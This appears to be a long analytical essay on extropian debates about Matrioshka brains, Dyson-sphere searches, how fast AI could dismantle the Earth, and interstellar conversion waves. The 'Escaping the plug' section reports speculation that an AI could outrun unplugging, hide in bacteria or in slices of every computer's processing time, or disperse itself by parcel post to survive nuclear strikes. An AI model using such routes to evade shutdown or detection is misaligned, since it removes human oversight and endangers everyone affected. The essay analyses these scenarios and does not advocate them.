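In July 1999, Bradbury called Jupiter brains "an obsolete concept" in reply to a list member, den Otter, who had mentioned them as something people needed help to visualise. He wrote that a body the size of Jupiter could not use a star's whole output without melting, and that if it were fairly solid, most of its energy would go into pumping coolant.

He was right that a computer the size of Jupiter would melt if it used the Sun's entire output. To radiate that much power, its surface would have to be at about 18,000 kelvin, three times the temperature of the Sun's surface.

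The compact design has shorter communication delays. Light crosses Jupiter's diameter in about half a second but takes 17 minutes to cross a shell as wide as the Earth's orbit. Bradbury tried to limit the shells' delays by having them send most of their messages inward, where distances are shorter, while their heat went outward. He also considered building each layer out of small Jupiter brains, but these would heat their neighbours on every side, and the extra shielding and cooling would eventually outweigh the benefit of shorter delays.

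Bradbury conceded that the best design depends on the size of the problem. A Jupiter brain might solve a limited set of problems fastest, while a Matrioshka brain would suit the largest problems. A solar system could support a few Jupiter brains. This largely settles the dispute, since a civilisation could build both designs.

### Wei Dai's cold core

In December 1999 the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that the design was thermodynamically inefficient, because every computing element polluted the others with waste heat. He proposed instead a single supercooled sphere that would compute reversibly and ship its unwanted bits to erasure sites at the edge of the civilisation or around black holes.

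Bradbury answered that his shells radiated only outward, so each shell's waste heat powered the next one out. Even if some heat leaked back, it would have little effect between widely spaced shells. A shell at a fifth of the temperature of the one inside it would raise the inner shell's temperature by less than 0.1 per cent.

Bradbury's answer to Dai's cold sphere was weaker. He quoted Drexler's estimate that mechanical nanocomputers running at a billion steps a second would give off about 10¹² watts per cubic metre, more than any coolant could carry away, and concluded that nobody could run a cubic metre of computronium for long. But Dai's sphere would hardly erase anything and could run slowly. If the losses come mainly from friction that rises with speed, running a thousand times slower cuts the heat about a millionfold. Dai's plan has a different drawback, because the sphere would need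 a blank bit for every used one it shipped out. Bradbury found the idea of dumping entropy into black holes "very interesting", though he thought it might be hard to carry out.

### Two shells worked through

The astronomer Jason Wright tested the nested design in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023). A two-shell example illustrates his result.

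A shell has to radiate as much power as it receives, or it would keep getting hotter. Its area grows with the square of its radius R, and the power from each square metre grows with the fourth power of its temperature T. If the star has radius R\* and temperature T\*, and the shell radiates only outward, then

T = T\* √(R\*/R)

For the Sun, this gives 394 kelvin at one astronomical unit (au), the Earth's distance from the Sun, and 79 kelvin at 25 au, between the orbits of Uranus and Neptune.

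The inner shell turns sunlight into electricity, and its computers turn all the electricity into heat, so it passes the Sun's whole output to the outer shell, but at 394 kelvin instead of 5,772. An ideal engine can convert a fraction 1 − T(cold)/T(hot) of its heat into useful work. Dividing that work by the Landauer limit at the shell's temperature gives the number of bits each shell can erase.

| | Inner shell | Outer shell fed by inner | Outer shell alone |
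|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the Sun (au) | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Temperature (K) | 394 | 79 | 79 |
| Temperature of heat source (K) | 5,772 | 394 | 5,772 |
| Power received (W) | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Share converted to work | 93% | 80% | 99% |
| Bits erased a second | 0.95 × 10⁴⁷ | 4.06 × 10⁴⁷ | 5.01 × 10⁴⁷ |

The two shells together erase 5.01 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second, exactly as many as the outer shell would erase alone. (Wright's formula makes all these figures a third higher, because thermal radiation carries away more entropy than the simple calculation allows.)

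This result doesn't depend on the distances chosen. The inner shell's erasures are proportional to 1/T₁ − 1/T\*, and the outer shell's to 1/T₂ − 1/T₁, so T₁ cancels and the total is proportional to 1/T₂ − 1/T\*. Every erasure adds entropy to the energy flowing outward. The temperatures of the star and the outermost shell determine how much entropy that flow can gain, so the inner shell's erasures leave less for the outer shell.

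Nesting performs worse with less efficient engines. Wright also used a standard formula for heat engines running at maximum power, in which the share of heat converted to work is 1 − √(T(cold)/T(hot)). With that formula, the two shells in the example erase 21 per cent fewer bits than the outer shell alone.

### What is left of the design

Wright concluded that Matrioshka brains are not the best arrangement for computing at the Landauer limit. This refutes Bradbury's claim that his architecture was optimal, at least for ideal computers. Bradbury's estimate of the total capacity still holds, because a single cold shell would also reach it.

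Bradbury's claim about the use of starlight is true in one sense. The two shells in the example do work equal to 173 per cent of the Sun's output, compared with 99 per cent for the outer shell alone, because the same energy does work twice. But each erasure takes five times as much energy in the inner shell, so the same amount of work performs fewer erasures there. The 30 per cent conversion that Bradbury gives for a single shell is also far below the thermodynamic limit. Three shells that each converted 30 per cent would reach his 90 per cent, but so would one shell with more efficient engines.

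Nesting does help if the engines cannot be improved. If every shell converted 30 per cent of its heat whatever the source, the inner shell would add about 20 per cent to the erasures in the example.

Nesting increases computing much more if the computers are far from the Landauer limit. An operation on such a machine may take the same energy at any temperature, so the amount of computing depends only on the amount of work. Two shells would then do about 76 per cent more computing than one. Wright calculated that five shells, at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvin, could do work equal to 3.56 times the star's output, and he accepted that this might justify a Matrioshka brain. Nvidia's H100 uses about 240 million times the room-temperature Landauer energy for each calculation (though a calculation involves many bits), so builders with today's chips would have good reason to nest their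 shells. The case for nesting gets weaker as the computers get better, but the design was meant to use the best computers physics allows.

Wright's calculation leaves out signal delay. With ideal engines, adding an inner shell does not reduce the total number of erasures, except through the overhead of running it. In the example, the inner shell would do 19 per cent of the work in a region that signals cross in 17 minutes, compared with seven hours for the outer shell. This shorter delay is a reason to build inner shells, though a different one from Bradbury's.

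### How cold to go

A larger shell is colder and can erase more bits, but the returns diminish quickly. A shell at 25 au has 625 times the area of one at 1 au but erases only 5.3 times as many bits. If mass grows with area, doubling the mass increases the number of bits erased by about 19 per cent. Wright therefore expected builders to prefer small, hot shells and to put their first collectors as close to the star as the machinery could withstand.

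Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, accepted this arithmetic but questioned the assumption that mass would be the scarce resource. Hot machines do the most computing per kilogram, while cold ones do the most per joule. A civilisation that meant to last a long time and had plenty of comets and other debris to build from might care more about saving energy than mass.

One solar system cannot supply enough material for the coldest complete shell Bradbury proposed. He wanted his outermost layer to radiate at or slightly above the temperature of the cosmic background, 2.7 kelvin. A shell at 3 kelvin would need a radius of at least 17,000 au. Spread over a shell that size, 10²⁶ kilograms of solids would form a film less than a nanometre thick, and a signal would take more than six months to cross from one side to the other. At 25 au, the same solids would provide more than half a kilogram per square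 metre, which is much more plausible.

### Looking for the waste heat

Dyson proposed his swarm as something astronomers might detect, because its waste heat would normally leave as infrared light. Dust around young stars also glows in the infrared, which makes false alarms common.

Searches of data from IRAS, an infrared satellite of the 1980s, found no strong candidates for Dyson spheres. Suazo and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, searched about five million stars within 1,000 light years and picked out seven that were unusually bright in the infrared. All were red dwarfs, the smallest and most common kind of star. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), also for *Project Hephaistos*, reported that Dyson spheres fitting the data would have temperatures of 100 to 275 kelvin and capture 7 to 17 per cent of their star's light. They found the stars otherwise normal and had no clear explanation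 for the extra infrared.

Within weeks of the first announcement, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, reported radio sources close to three of the seven candidates, labelled A, B and G. Red dwarfs seldom emit steady radio waves, but distant galaxies with active black holes often do, and a dusty one behind a star could also supply the infrared, which would be a simpler explanation. Sharper radio images in 2025 confirmed such a galaxy behind G. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, then found significant contamination of B and C, suggestive evidence of it for A and marginal evidence for E and F, while D still appeared uncontaminated.

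The James Webb Space Telescope settled the cases of D and E. In a further *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star and no sign of extra infrared from the stars themselves. A Dyson sphere at the fitted temperature would be too close to its star for the telescope to separate them, so its infrared would appear to come from the star. WISE, the satellite behind the original infrared data, could not separate the galaxies from the stars because it blurs together anything within about six to twelve arcseconds.

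The 2024 search underestimated this risk because it applied the chance of an accidental alignment, about 1 in 80,000, only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. Some of those stars were detected only because a background galaxy made them look brighter. Applied to all five million stars, the same chance gives about 60 alignments instead of two or three. Zackrisson and colleagues considered 60 too high, because other checks would have removed many of those alignments, but they thought faint dusty galaxies could well explain all seven candidates.

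None of this rules out Matrioshka brains. The 2024 search began with stars visible in ordinary light, so it could not have found a completely enclosed star. Astronomers would see mainly the outermost shell, and Garrett points out that past searches were sensitive only to temperatures of roughly 100 to 600 kelvin, so the 79-kelvin shell in the example would be too cold. He argues that existing surveys at longer wavelengths could reveal cold machinery around nearby stars if it gave off about 10²⁰ watts, less than a millionth of the Sun's output. Limits on whole galaxies are looser. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026), an earlier survey of about 100,000 galaxies could exclude only galaxies where technology captured at least 50 to 80 per cent of the starlight.

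### A brain that stays at home

The novelist Charles Stross gave another reason why such brains might be hard to find. In *Accelerando* (2005), the descendants of humans and their software take the planets apart and build a Matrioshka brain around the Sun. Travellers to another star discover that older civilisations have done the same and then stayed at home. Their minds depend on exchanging more data with their neighbours than any interstellar link can carry, so anyone who left would first have to become much simpler.

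Stross (2001) had made a related argument about delay in *That swell spike*, posted to the extropians' list. He wrote that a faster clock can push more bits down a channel but cannot make them arrive sooner, so a singularity spread over light-hours would run several orders of magnitude more slowly than one confined to a planet. A message takes seven hours to cross the 25 au shell but more than four years to reach the nearest star, over 5,000 times as long.

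This is a good reason for a large mind not to move, but it does not prevent the mind from sending out machines. A small self-copying probe needs very little bandwidth and could build a second brain at the next star.

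## The 2002 debate on how fast the Earth could be converted

Bradbury planned to dismantle planets to build his computing shells, but he thought the Earth would be one of the last. In May 2002 he argued with Eugen Leitl and another member of the extropians' list, Lee Corbin, about how long people would have between the arrival of a superhuman machine and the conversion of the Earth. The thread was called "Post Singularity Earth".

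### A thousand years or a thousand minutes

Corbin doubted that an AI would leave even the last 1 per cent of the Earth alone, and wondered how much material that was. Bradbury (2002) calculated that it would be 6.5 × 10¹¹ tons per person for a population of ten billion. This is a hundred times too high because he used the mass of the whole planet, but the correct figure is still about six billion tonnes per person.

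Bradbury then argued that the Earth would be safe for a while. Removing its interior would also remove its gravity, and so its atmosphere. Turning the interior into computronium in place would require cooling towers 100 kilometres high all over the surface. He expected AIs to start with bodies rich in carbon, so he put Titan and Triton, the largest moons of Saturn and Neptune, near the top of his list of targets. Uranus and everything beyond it came next, and the iron cores of planets came last. However clever the AIs were, they would need time and energy to lift material out of gravity wells and move it around the solar system. He thought people would have at least a thousand years to adapt.

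Differences in gravity justify only part of this order. Lifting a kilogram off Triton takes about 1 million joules, off Titan 3.5 million and off the Earth 63 million, but lifting one out of Uranus takes about 230 million. Sunlight is also 900 times weaker at Triton than at the Earth. Leitl's list was more convincing. It began with small rocks, because they are already in pieces and have little gravity, and went on to the Moon. He accepted that growth had physical limits, but thought it would "not take many years to dim the Sun".

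Corbin (2002) agreed that an AI would have little use for the iron core. But he wrote that in some likely scenarios people would not have a thousand minutes, let alone a thousand years. He asked why a superintelligent AI could not transform the surface within days or weeks. Leitl thought that the fuel on the surface and in the top few metres of soil was enough to do it in a few days. People might survive if the AI knocked them out and wrapped them in cocoons, either to keep them alive or to copy their minds. Leitl expected most people to die within hours or days without such protection.

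The participants disagreed partly because they had different amounts of matter in mind. The top three metres of the land make up about a ten-millionth of the Earth's mass, so an AI that converted all of it would still have almost the whole planet left to convert.

### Whether the first material has to be good

Bradbury's main objection to "a few days" was that the AI would first have to invent its computronium. Citing Drexler, Bradbury wrote that atoms can fill a cubic nanometre in 10¹⁴⁸ different patterns, and that even the most advanced AI could not explore a fraction of these in a few days. This is certainly true of a search that tries every pattern, because at the Landauer limit and room temperature, the Sun's whole output would power fewer than 10⁵³ bit erasures in three days.

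But designers do not try every pattern. A protein made of 114 amino acids also has about 10¹⁴⁸ possible sequences, and evolution has produced many useful proteins longer than that after testing only a tiny fraction of them. Evolution took a very long time, but unlike designers, it worked without foresight.

Corbin replied that the AI would hardly need the best possible arrangement. Leitl agreed that a material could be very useful without being optimal, and said that the known constraints almost determined the design. He thought people could make computronium with the technology of 2002 after about a decade of research. He was probably too optimistic about human engineers, since nobody has made it yet, though nobody has seriously tried.

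Leitl and Bradbury also meant different things by "computronium". Leitl meant any of several kinds of molecular cellular automaton, made of ordinary matter and not necessarily optimal. Bradbury meant hardware partly optimised for a particular problem, which its owner might keep rebuilding as the problems changed. He saw that redesigning hardware takes time. The owner can start work at once on whatever general-purpose hardware is available, or design something better first and perhaps still finish sooner. This trade-off helps Corbin's case more than Bradbury's, because an AI in a hurry could cover the ground with mediocre computers and use them to design their replacements.

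### Escaping the plug

Bradbury also expected people to fight back by unplugging their computers. An AI would have to grow faster than they could unplug it, so it would do best to get away from them. He thought an unnoticed assault on the solar system might work better than a noticed one on the Earth. When Corbin objected that reaching space is much harder than spreading across the Earth's surface, Bradbury answered that very little matter would have to be sent. For example, someone could land a single nanorobot on a nearby asteroid, and the AI could then beam it better and better designs.

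Corbin doubted that an AI would care about asteroids at first. He thought it would consume tons of material in its first minutes and think so fast that anything even a few kilometres away would seem extremely distant. Leitl asked why people always assumed a single mind. He pictured a population of machines that reproduced and were scattered around the world by hypersonic aircraft or missiles. Freitas's figures support him on dispersal. With a million evenly spaced starting points, machines drifting at wind speed would cover the Earth in about 40 minutes.

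Bradbury thought a concentrated AI could be detected by its heat, because it would use a great deal of power in a small space. He wondered whether 4,000 nuclear weapons would be enough to destroy one. Corbin suggested that, to survive hydrogen bombs, an AI could send parts of itself around the world by parcel post and wait a day before seizing the Earth's crust. Bradbury had already conceded that heat would not expose an AI that hid inside the world's bacteria or took 1 per cent of every computer's processing time.

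Corbin concluded that designers had to give AIs a built-in reason to be "reasonably nice" to people. His standard was low enough that forcibly copying people into computers and transmitting them away from the Earth would meet it. Leitl answered that the constraints would have to be watertight and that designers would also have to keep the machines from evolving out of them. He preferred to slow the process down so that more people could keep up.

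### How many minds fit in a cubic centimetre

Corbin had asked how much matter an AI would need for prolonged growth. Bradbury estimated that one cubic centimetre of nanocomputers could match 100,000 human brains, and that a "1 km" asteroid would therefore equal 4.2 × 10²⁰ brains. His volume is correct for an asteroid with a radius of one kilometre. Leitl thought a cubic centimetre would hold less than one person, because the limit was storage rather than processing speed. He thought one human mind would take up about as much room as a small orange or a glass of water.

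The answer depends on how many bits a person needs. Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁵ bits for a brain would fit on about sixty of today's two-terabyte memory cards, with a total volume of ten cubic centimetres. At Drexler's density of about ten atoms per bit, the same brain would need less than a millionth of a cubic centimetre. A mind that took up as much space as a glass of water at that density would need about 10²⁴ bits, or one for every hundred or so atoms in the brain. Leitl may have wanted that much detail, or he may have allowed much more room for the machinery around each bit. He said the size of the basic computing element was hard to quantify, and by December 2002 he said "maybe, maybe not" to one person per sugar cube.

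Heat is a more serious problem for Bradbury's asteroid, as he partly recognised. The nanocomputers he had in mind would give off about a million watts per cubic centimetre, or ten watts for each brain they replace. A solid ball one kilometre in radius, with a surface at 1,000 kelvin, could radiate only 7 × 10¹¹ watts. That is enough for about 70 billion brains, about one six-billionth of the number he calculated. Leitl's plan to spread the rock out into thin, sunlit surfaces was better.

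### Heat at the Earth's surface

Bradbury took his argument about detection from Freitas's study of machines that eat the biosphere. Freitas had calculated that the machines would need about twenty months to do this if they warmed the globe by only 4°C. Hal Finney objected on the list that this scenario "just doesn't make sense", because people would eventually notice the machines anyway. An AI that did not mind being noticed could go faster.

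In Freitas's calculation, the machines double in number at full speed until their heat brings the Earth to a chosen temperature. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the one before, because twice as many machines must stay within the same heat limit. At a limit of 27°C, the slowdown starts when the machines have consumed only 0.001 per cent of the world's living matter, and the last 17 doublings take about seven months.

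Freitas's heat figure is probably too high. He assumed 100 million joules per kilogram, Drexler's estimate for each kilogram of finished machinery, but Freitas's times fit that figure only if it applies to every kilogram of living matter. Carbon limits the machinery to 23 per cent of that mass, and half of the machinery is built in the last doubling, so that doubling should release about a ninth of the heat he used. He also estimated that burning the entire biosphere would release 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat he assigned to the last doubling. The table gives the time for the whole slowdown with each amount of heat.

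| Average surface temperature | Freitas's heat | A ninth of the heat |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C (4°C of warming) | 3.3 years | 4.5 months |
| 27°C | 7 months | 26 days |
| 47°C | 3 months | 11 days |
| 100°C | 1 month | 3.6 days |

(Freitas's twenty months covers only the last doubling, which is about half of the 3.3 years.)

Living matter could therefore be converted in Leitl's "few days", but only if the Earth's average surface temperature rose to the boiling point of water. That fits his expectation that unprotected people would die.

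A shortage of sulphur could also slow the machines down. Freitas found that the designs of the time needed far more sulphur than living things or rocks contain, which might make each generation take up to 41 times as long, or three and a half days instead of two hours. Better designs might need less sulphur.

Peter McCluskey, writing to another mailing list in May 2000, pointed out that machines could kill living things first and digest them later. He reckoned that if they turned a tenth of the local living matter into copies of themselves and stored the rest, the destruction could spread about ten times faster than Freitas's heat limit suggests. He was also disturbed by the implication that detection was the hardest part of defence. Bradbury had argued that existing sensors could find very small hot spots, and Freitas calculated that a thermometer could reveal machines feeding on methane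 on the seabed once they weighed about 20,000 tonnes in total. McCluskey answered that people often detect wildfires and invasions early and still fail to stop them.

### Taking the whole planet apart

Converting the rest of the Earth is a different kind of job, because most of the material lies under thousands of kilometres of rock. To take a planet apart, a builder has to lift every piece of it against the gravity of whatever remains. For a ball of uniform density, with mass M and radius R, the total energy is

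E = 3GM²/(5R)

Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity would take about 2.2 × 10³² joules, or 37 million joules per kilogram, if its density were uniform. The true figure is about a tenth higher because the core is denser than the mantle. The Sun gives off this much energy in a week. Bigger planets would take much more energy to dismantle. According to Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere*, Dyson estimated in his 1960 paper that taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would take about 800 years of the Sun's output.

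The sunlight that reaches the Earth would take 40 million years to supply the energy needed to dismantle the planet. To do it faster, an AI would first have to build enormous collectors around the Sun, using material from somewhere other than the Earth. This is a better reason than carbon for Bradbury's view that the Earth would be converted late.

The waste heat is harder to deal with than the energy supply. A surface the size of the Earth's at 1,000 kelvin radiates about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts. If all the energy used to dismantle the planet became heat at that surface, radiating it away would take about 240,000 years. If only 1 per cent did, it would take 2,400 years, still longer than Bradbury's thousand years. Turning the material into machines before lifting it would add more heat. At 100 million joules per kilogram, this would release nearly three times the energy needed to take the planet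 apart, so the builders would do better to process the rock in space.

Leitl had raised the heat problem in July 1999, when Bradbury was proposing to dismantle Mercury in eleven days with power beamed down from solar collectors. Bradbury (1999) replied in *Planetary Dismantlement*, suggesting radiators that would grow outward into space on top of tall diamond-like stalks. Coolant would circulate through them, and gaps would let the power beams reach the ground. As the work sped up, the stalks would grow from the bottom and the radiating surface would expand.

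The radiators would not need much material. If the Earth were dismantled in one year and 1 per cent of the energy used were lost as heat, they would have to shed 7 × 10²² watts. At 1,000 kelvin, this would require a sphere about 315,000 kilometres in radius, most of the way to the Moon. At one kilogram per square metre, the figure Bradbury used, the sphere would weigh about a five-millionth as much as the Earth. But the coolant would weigh nearly 1 per cent as much as the Earth if each kilogram carried a million joules and travelled at a kilometre a second.

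Bradbury also suggested a simpler method, letting the departing rock carry the heat away. If 1 per cent of the energy is wasted, each kilogram of rock must carry away about 370,000 joules, enough to warm it by around 400°C. The rock could then cool in space, where there is plenty of room for radiators. So 2,400 years is not a real minimum if the machinery is extremely efficient. But Bradbury expected to lose 10 to 30 per cent just in turning laser light into electricity. A 10 per cent loss would produce more than enough heat to melt the rock, so the builders would probably need his radiators as well.

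### How fast industry could double

Leitl's estimate of a few days and Bradbury's estimate of eleven days both assume machines that can copy themselves very quickly. Recent writers have asked how fast industry could grow without such machines if AI could do all the thinking and robots could do all the physical work.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe three stages. AI first directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers, and factories full of robots build more factories and robots. Finally, nanotechnology takes over. They estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. One of their methods divides the value that US factories add in a year by the value of their buildings and equipment. The result is about a half, so factories that made only more factories would double in about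 two years, and better management by AI might shorten this to one.

They expect later doublings to come faster, because industries usually get cheaper as they produce more. They estimate that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, which puts *a* between 0.2 and 1 in the equation for Yudkowsky's argument. They suggest that doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit fly populations in ideal conditions double in about a day and rat populations in about six weeks.

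On the Earth, growth would stop when energy ran short. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the planet could run 10¹⁴ robots as efficient as human bodies, a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far. Reaching that number takes 30 doublings. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the process takes about six years, and the first three doublings take half of that time. The full range of their assumptions gives two to ten years. If each robot weighed 100 kilograms, the final population would weigh about twice as much as all living things, but less than two billionths as much as the Earth.

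In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, one reader asked why it treated the rate at which fruit flies multiply as an upper bound, since engineers might do better than evolution. One of the authors agreed that this was a mistake, but said that fruit flies might also be too simple to rebuild an economy, so the true limit could be faster or slower. The author also pointed out that people consume about 80 per cent of what the economy produces and reinvest 20 per cent. If that continued, growth would be five times slower than the estimate, which assumes that everything is reinvested.

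Another reader proposed starting with engineered "fruit flies" instead of robots. A thousand of them, doubling every two days, could produce a trillion kilograms of living material in 100 days, which would then merge into ten billion large biological robots. A critic replied that designing such creatures would mean searching an exponentially large space of possibilities and would require an understanding of biology that only a superintelligence could have. This is the same objection Bradbury made in 2002, but it is stronger here because the fruit flies have to work properly from the start, while a mediocre first layer of computronium would still be useful.

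Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, made a more detailed estimate from US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He replaced workers with robots and computers and calculated the fastest rate at which such an economy could reproduce all its own inputs. It would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays, without new technology. If people consumed half the output, it would still double every 20 months. Binder also argues that people reinvest so little today because extra factories are useless without workers to staff them. Growth would be slower at the start, and he expects electricity generation to take about four years to double for the first time.

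In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) makes the fair point that Binder showed that an industrial explosion is possible but said very little about how likely it is. Binder assumes an AI that can do all the work people do, and admits that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. He argues that it would be hard to stop every country from building a fully automated economy once one country could, but laws and public opposition might still delay it considerably.

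These estimates can also be used to test Bradbury's figure of a thousand years. The world now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so its energy use would have to double 44 times to equal the Sun's output, which is enough to take the Earth apart in a week. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, this would take 44 years, if industry could grow as fast in space as on the ground. Spreading the same 44 doublings over a thousand years gives growth of about 3 per cent a year, roughly the world economy's current rate. Bradbury's estimate therefore implies that superhuman machines would hardly speed up growth. Moving material between planets would cause delays, but even if these added five years to every doubling, all 44 would take only about 260 years.

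## Leitl and Hanson: a wave of conversion spreading between the stars

Machines that had converted the matter around one star could send copies of themselves to the next. Moravec pictured a bubble of mind expanding at nearly the speed of light, but never explained how anything could travel that fast. Leitl (2000), in *predictions if wave passed here*, proposed a method to the extropians' mailing list and drew a bleak conclusion about the fate of anyone in the wave's path.

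### Leitl's seeds

Leitl's machines would first take apart a boulder of about a cubic mile and use the material to build a large array of microwave transmitters orbiting their star. The array would push a sail of carbon mesh carrying a "seed", a self-copying machine weighing much less than 100 kilograms. He expected the sail to accelerate at a few times Earth's gravity and get very close to the speed of light. The machines would launch many seeds, because some would hit something on the way.

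To brake, a seed would release a second sail. The microwaves would push this sail ahead and bounce off it onto the front of the seed, slowing the seed. A seed could also carry a fusion engine boosted with antimatter. At the new star, the seed would copy itself in days or weeks. These pioneers would stay and adapt, and waves of successor species would follow them.

Leitl did not work out the numbers. If a seed and its sail weigh ten kilograms together and accelerate at three times the Earth's gravity, the transmitters would need about 44 billion watts at first. The beam pushes less strongly as the sail speeds up, so maintaining that acceleration at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take almost 9 trillion watts, a little under half of what the world uses today. Near the Earth's orbit, that much sunlight falls on a square 80 kilometres on a side, so a cubic mile of rock would provide plenty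 of material for the collectors.

Keeping the beam focused is much harder. The sail would be two light years away by the time it reached that speed. The array would have to be three times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun to keep one-centimetre microwaves focused on a kilometre-wide sail that far away. Leitl knew that the beam would spread, but launching more seeds does not solve this problem. Infrared lasers, with waves ten thousand times shorter, would need an array only about 45,000 kilometres wide. *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026) considers an energy source that already exists. Pulsars, which are spinning neutron stars, accelerate particles to enormous energies and might accelerate electrically charged probes in the same way.

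### How much warning

Light from a front that starts at distance d arrives after a time d/c, and the front itself, moving at speed v, arrives after d/v. The warning time is the difference:

d(1/v − 1/c)

A front that starts 100 light years away and moves at 0.99c arrives about a year after its light. Stops would lengthen that warning to about seven years if the seeds travelled ten light years at a time, sped up and braked at three times the Earth's gravity, and spent two weeks copying themselves at each star. Faster vessels would leave almost no warning. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a vessel so fast that a year's journey takes less than an hour on board. Its signals would arrive only 0.15 seconds before it did.

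Leitl thought that if a wave had passed here, it would be "not observable, since no survivors". People can exist only where no front has arrived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence of how common fronts are. The rest of the sky is better evidence, to a degree that depends on how fast the fronts move. If fronts start at random places and times, and the universe's expansion is ignored, the number that could have reached the Earth by now is proportional to the cube of their speed. Of the fronts whose starting light has had time to reach the Earth, the share that have not yet arrived is therefore 1 − (v/c)³, where v is the speed of the fronts and c is the speed of light.

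| Speed of front | Warning from 100 light years | Share visible but not yet here |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 900 years | 99.9% |
| 0.5c | 100 years | 87.5% |
| 0.9c | 11 years | 27% |
| 0.99c | 1 year | 3% |

If conversion fronts move at half the speed of light, an empty sky is good evidence that they are rare. If they move at 99% of the speed of light, an empty sky is much weaker evidence, because nearly every front that people could have seen would already have reached and killed them.

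### What the front leaves behind

Leitl did not expect the pioneers to be intelligent. He compared them to RNA molecules copying themselves along a tube of nutrients, where the fastest copiers reach the far end first. Intelligence would add to what each pioneer had to copy. Advanced beings far behind the front might have invented the seeds, which could then have lost their intelligence along the way.

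Robin Hanson had already analysed this kind of selection. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagined seeds that land at "oases" such as stars, grow, and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so the first to land gets it. If a colony launches N seeds, and it takes A launches for one seed to survive the flight, the colony has on average

G = N/A

successors. Suppose that colonies at the front had two successors each. Some of them could leave a little earlier, or build fewer but faster seeds, without dying out. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This would go on until G fell to 1, when a colony might launch a million seeds and expect one to survive.

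Such colonists would devote a lot of resources to making their seeds tougher. If one seed in a trillion survives a flight, halving the danger per light year raises the chance of survival to one in a million, and halving the danger again raises it to one in a thousand.

Colonists at the front would stay at an oasis while they could grow quickly there, and leave when growth slowed. They would use up whatever supported fast growth and ignore slow projects such as mining a star or collecting most of its light. Anyone left behind would hurry after the front. The wave would miss some oases entirely. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves most of the tree trunks and occasionally an untouched sapling. He told Wei Dai in March 1998 that a wave might have passed through this part of space without staying long.

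Hanson pointed out that Leitl's prediction differed from his own. Hanson's model selects for pioneers that move on, while Leitl's pioneers stay where they settle. Hanson asked for engineering estimates of how fast colonies could grow, what it would take to make seeds, and how many seeds would be lost in flight.

Leitl's copying time is part of the answer. If a colony doubles every week and the next star is ten years away, ten more weeks of growth produces a thousand times as many seeds and delays arrival by only 2 per cent of the travel time. Even Hanson's colonists would then stay until they had used everything they could convert quickly. On the estimates in the 2002 debate, that could include all life on Earth. It would certainly include small asteroids. The solar system still has plenty of those, so if a wave did pass, the solar system was probably one of the oases it missed.

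Hanson's model also predicts a distant "wall" of activity where the front is now, and perhaps abandoned mines and launchers nearby. The model's main gap, as he acknowledged, is that slower colonists with different preferences might follow and use what the first wave left. A second wave moving at 79 per cent of the first one's speed would have covered about half the first one's volume.

### Whether anyone could stop it

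Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, asked why everyone assumed that technologically advanced beings would lack compassion. She suggested that humanity lives in a "cosmic nursery", which older species leave alone until its inhabitants grow up or destroy themselves. These species, she wrote, could make enforceable agreements to spare inhabited worlds and post machines nearby to guard them.

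Leitl replied that guards would need a massive presence to intercept the seeds, and that anyone who could maintain one would already be at the centre of an expanding bubble: "You're then the enemy." He compared such protection to defences against grey goo, which might do more harm than the goo itself. Atkins answered that intentions matter as well as power. Her protectors would only have to arrive first and steer the front around the places they wanted to protect, without stopping all of it.

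Atkins was right that a guarded planet is much better off than a converted one, however powerful the guards are. Physics also supports her argument a little. A ten-kilogram seed travelling at 0.99c carries as much energy as 1,300 megatons of TNT, but it has to slow down before it can copy itself, which makes it easier to destroy. The guards would still have to be in place before the front arrived, so her argument works only if the first species to expand was considerate, or if considerate species expand as fast as the others.

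Hal Finney suggested that colonisers could build fixed principles into their daughter colonies, so that evolution would matter less than it does on Earth. Hanson thought the real difficulty was commitment. Companies would all gain by agreeing to keep prices high, but each would gain more by secretly undercutting the rest. In the same way, a few "sooners" could run ahead of the official colonists, and by the time the police reached a star, the sooners would have left for another. A single coloniser could prevent this if nobody got ahead of it.

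Bradbury doubted that expanding would bring much gain. In April 2000 he listed three possible reasons why nobody had colonised the whole galaxy: intelligent life might be rare, it might value diversity or have moral objections, or widely scattered computronium might bring such diminishing returns that endless expansion was pointless. The signal delay between stars might keep one mind at home, as in Stross's novel, but it would not prevent that mind from sending out seeds. Leitl also pointed out to Atkins that even inward-looking minds could gain from more computers working in parallel.

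### Eternity in six hours

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a civilisation could send probes directly to other galaxies. It would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use their power to launch material for collectors around the Sun. The collectors would beam back more power, speeding up the work. If each batch of rock took five years to turn into working collectors, dismantling Mercury would take 31 years.

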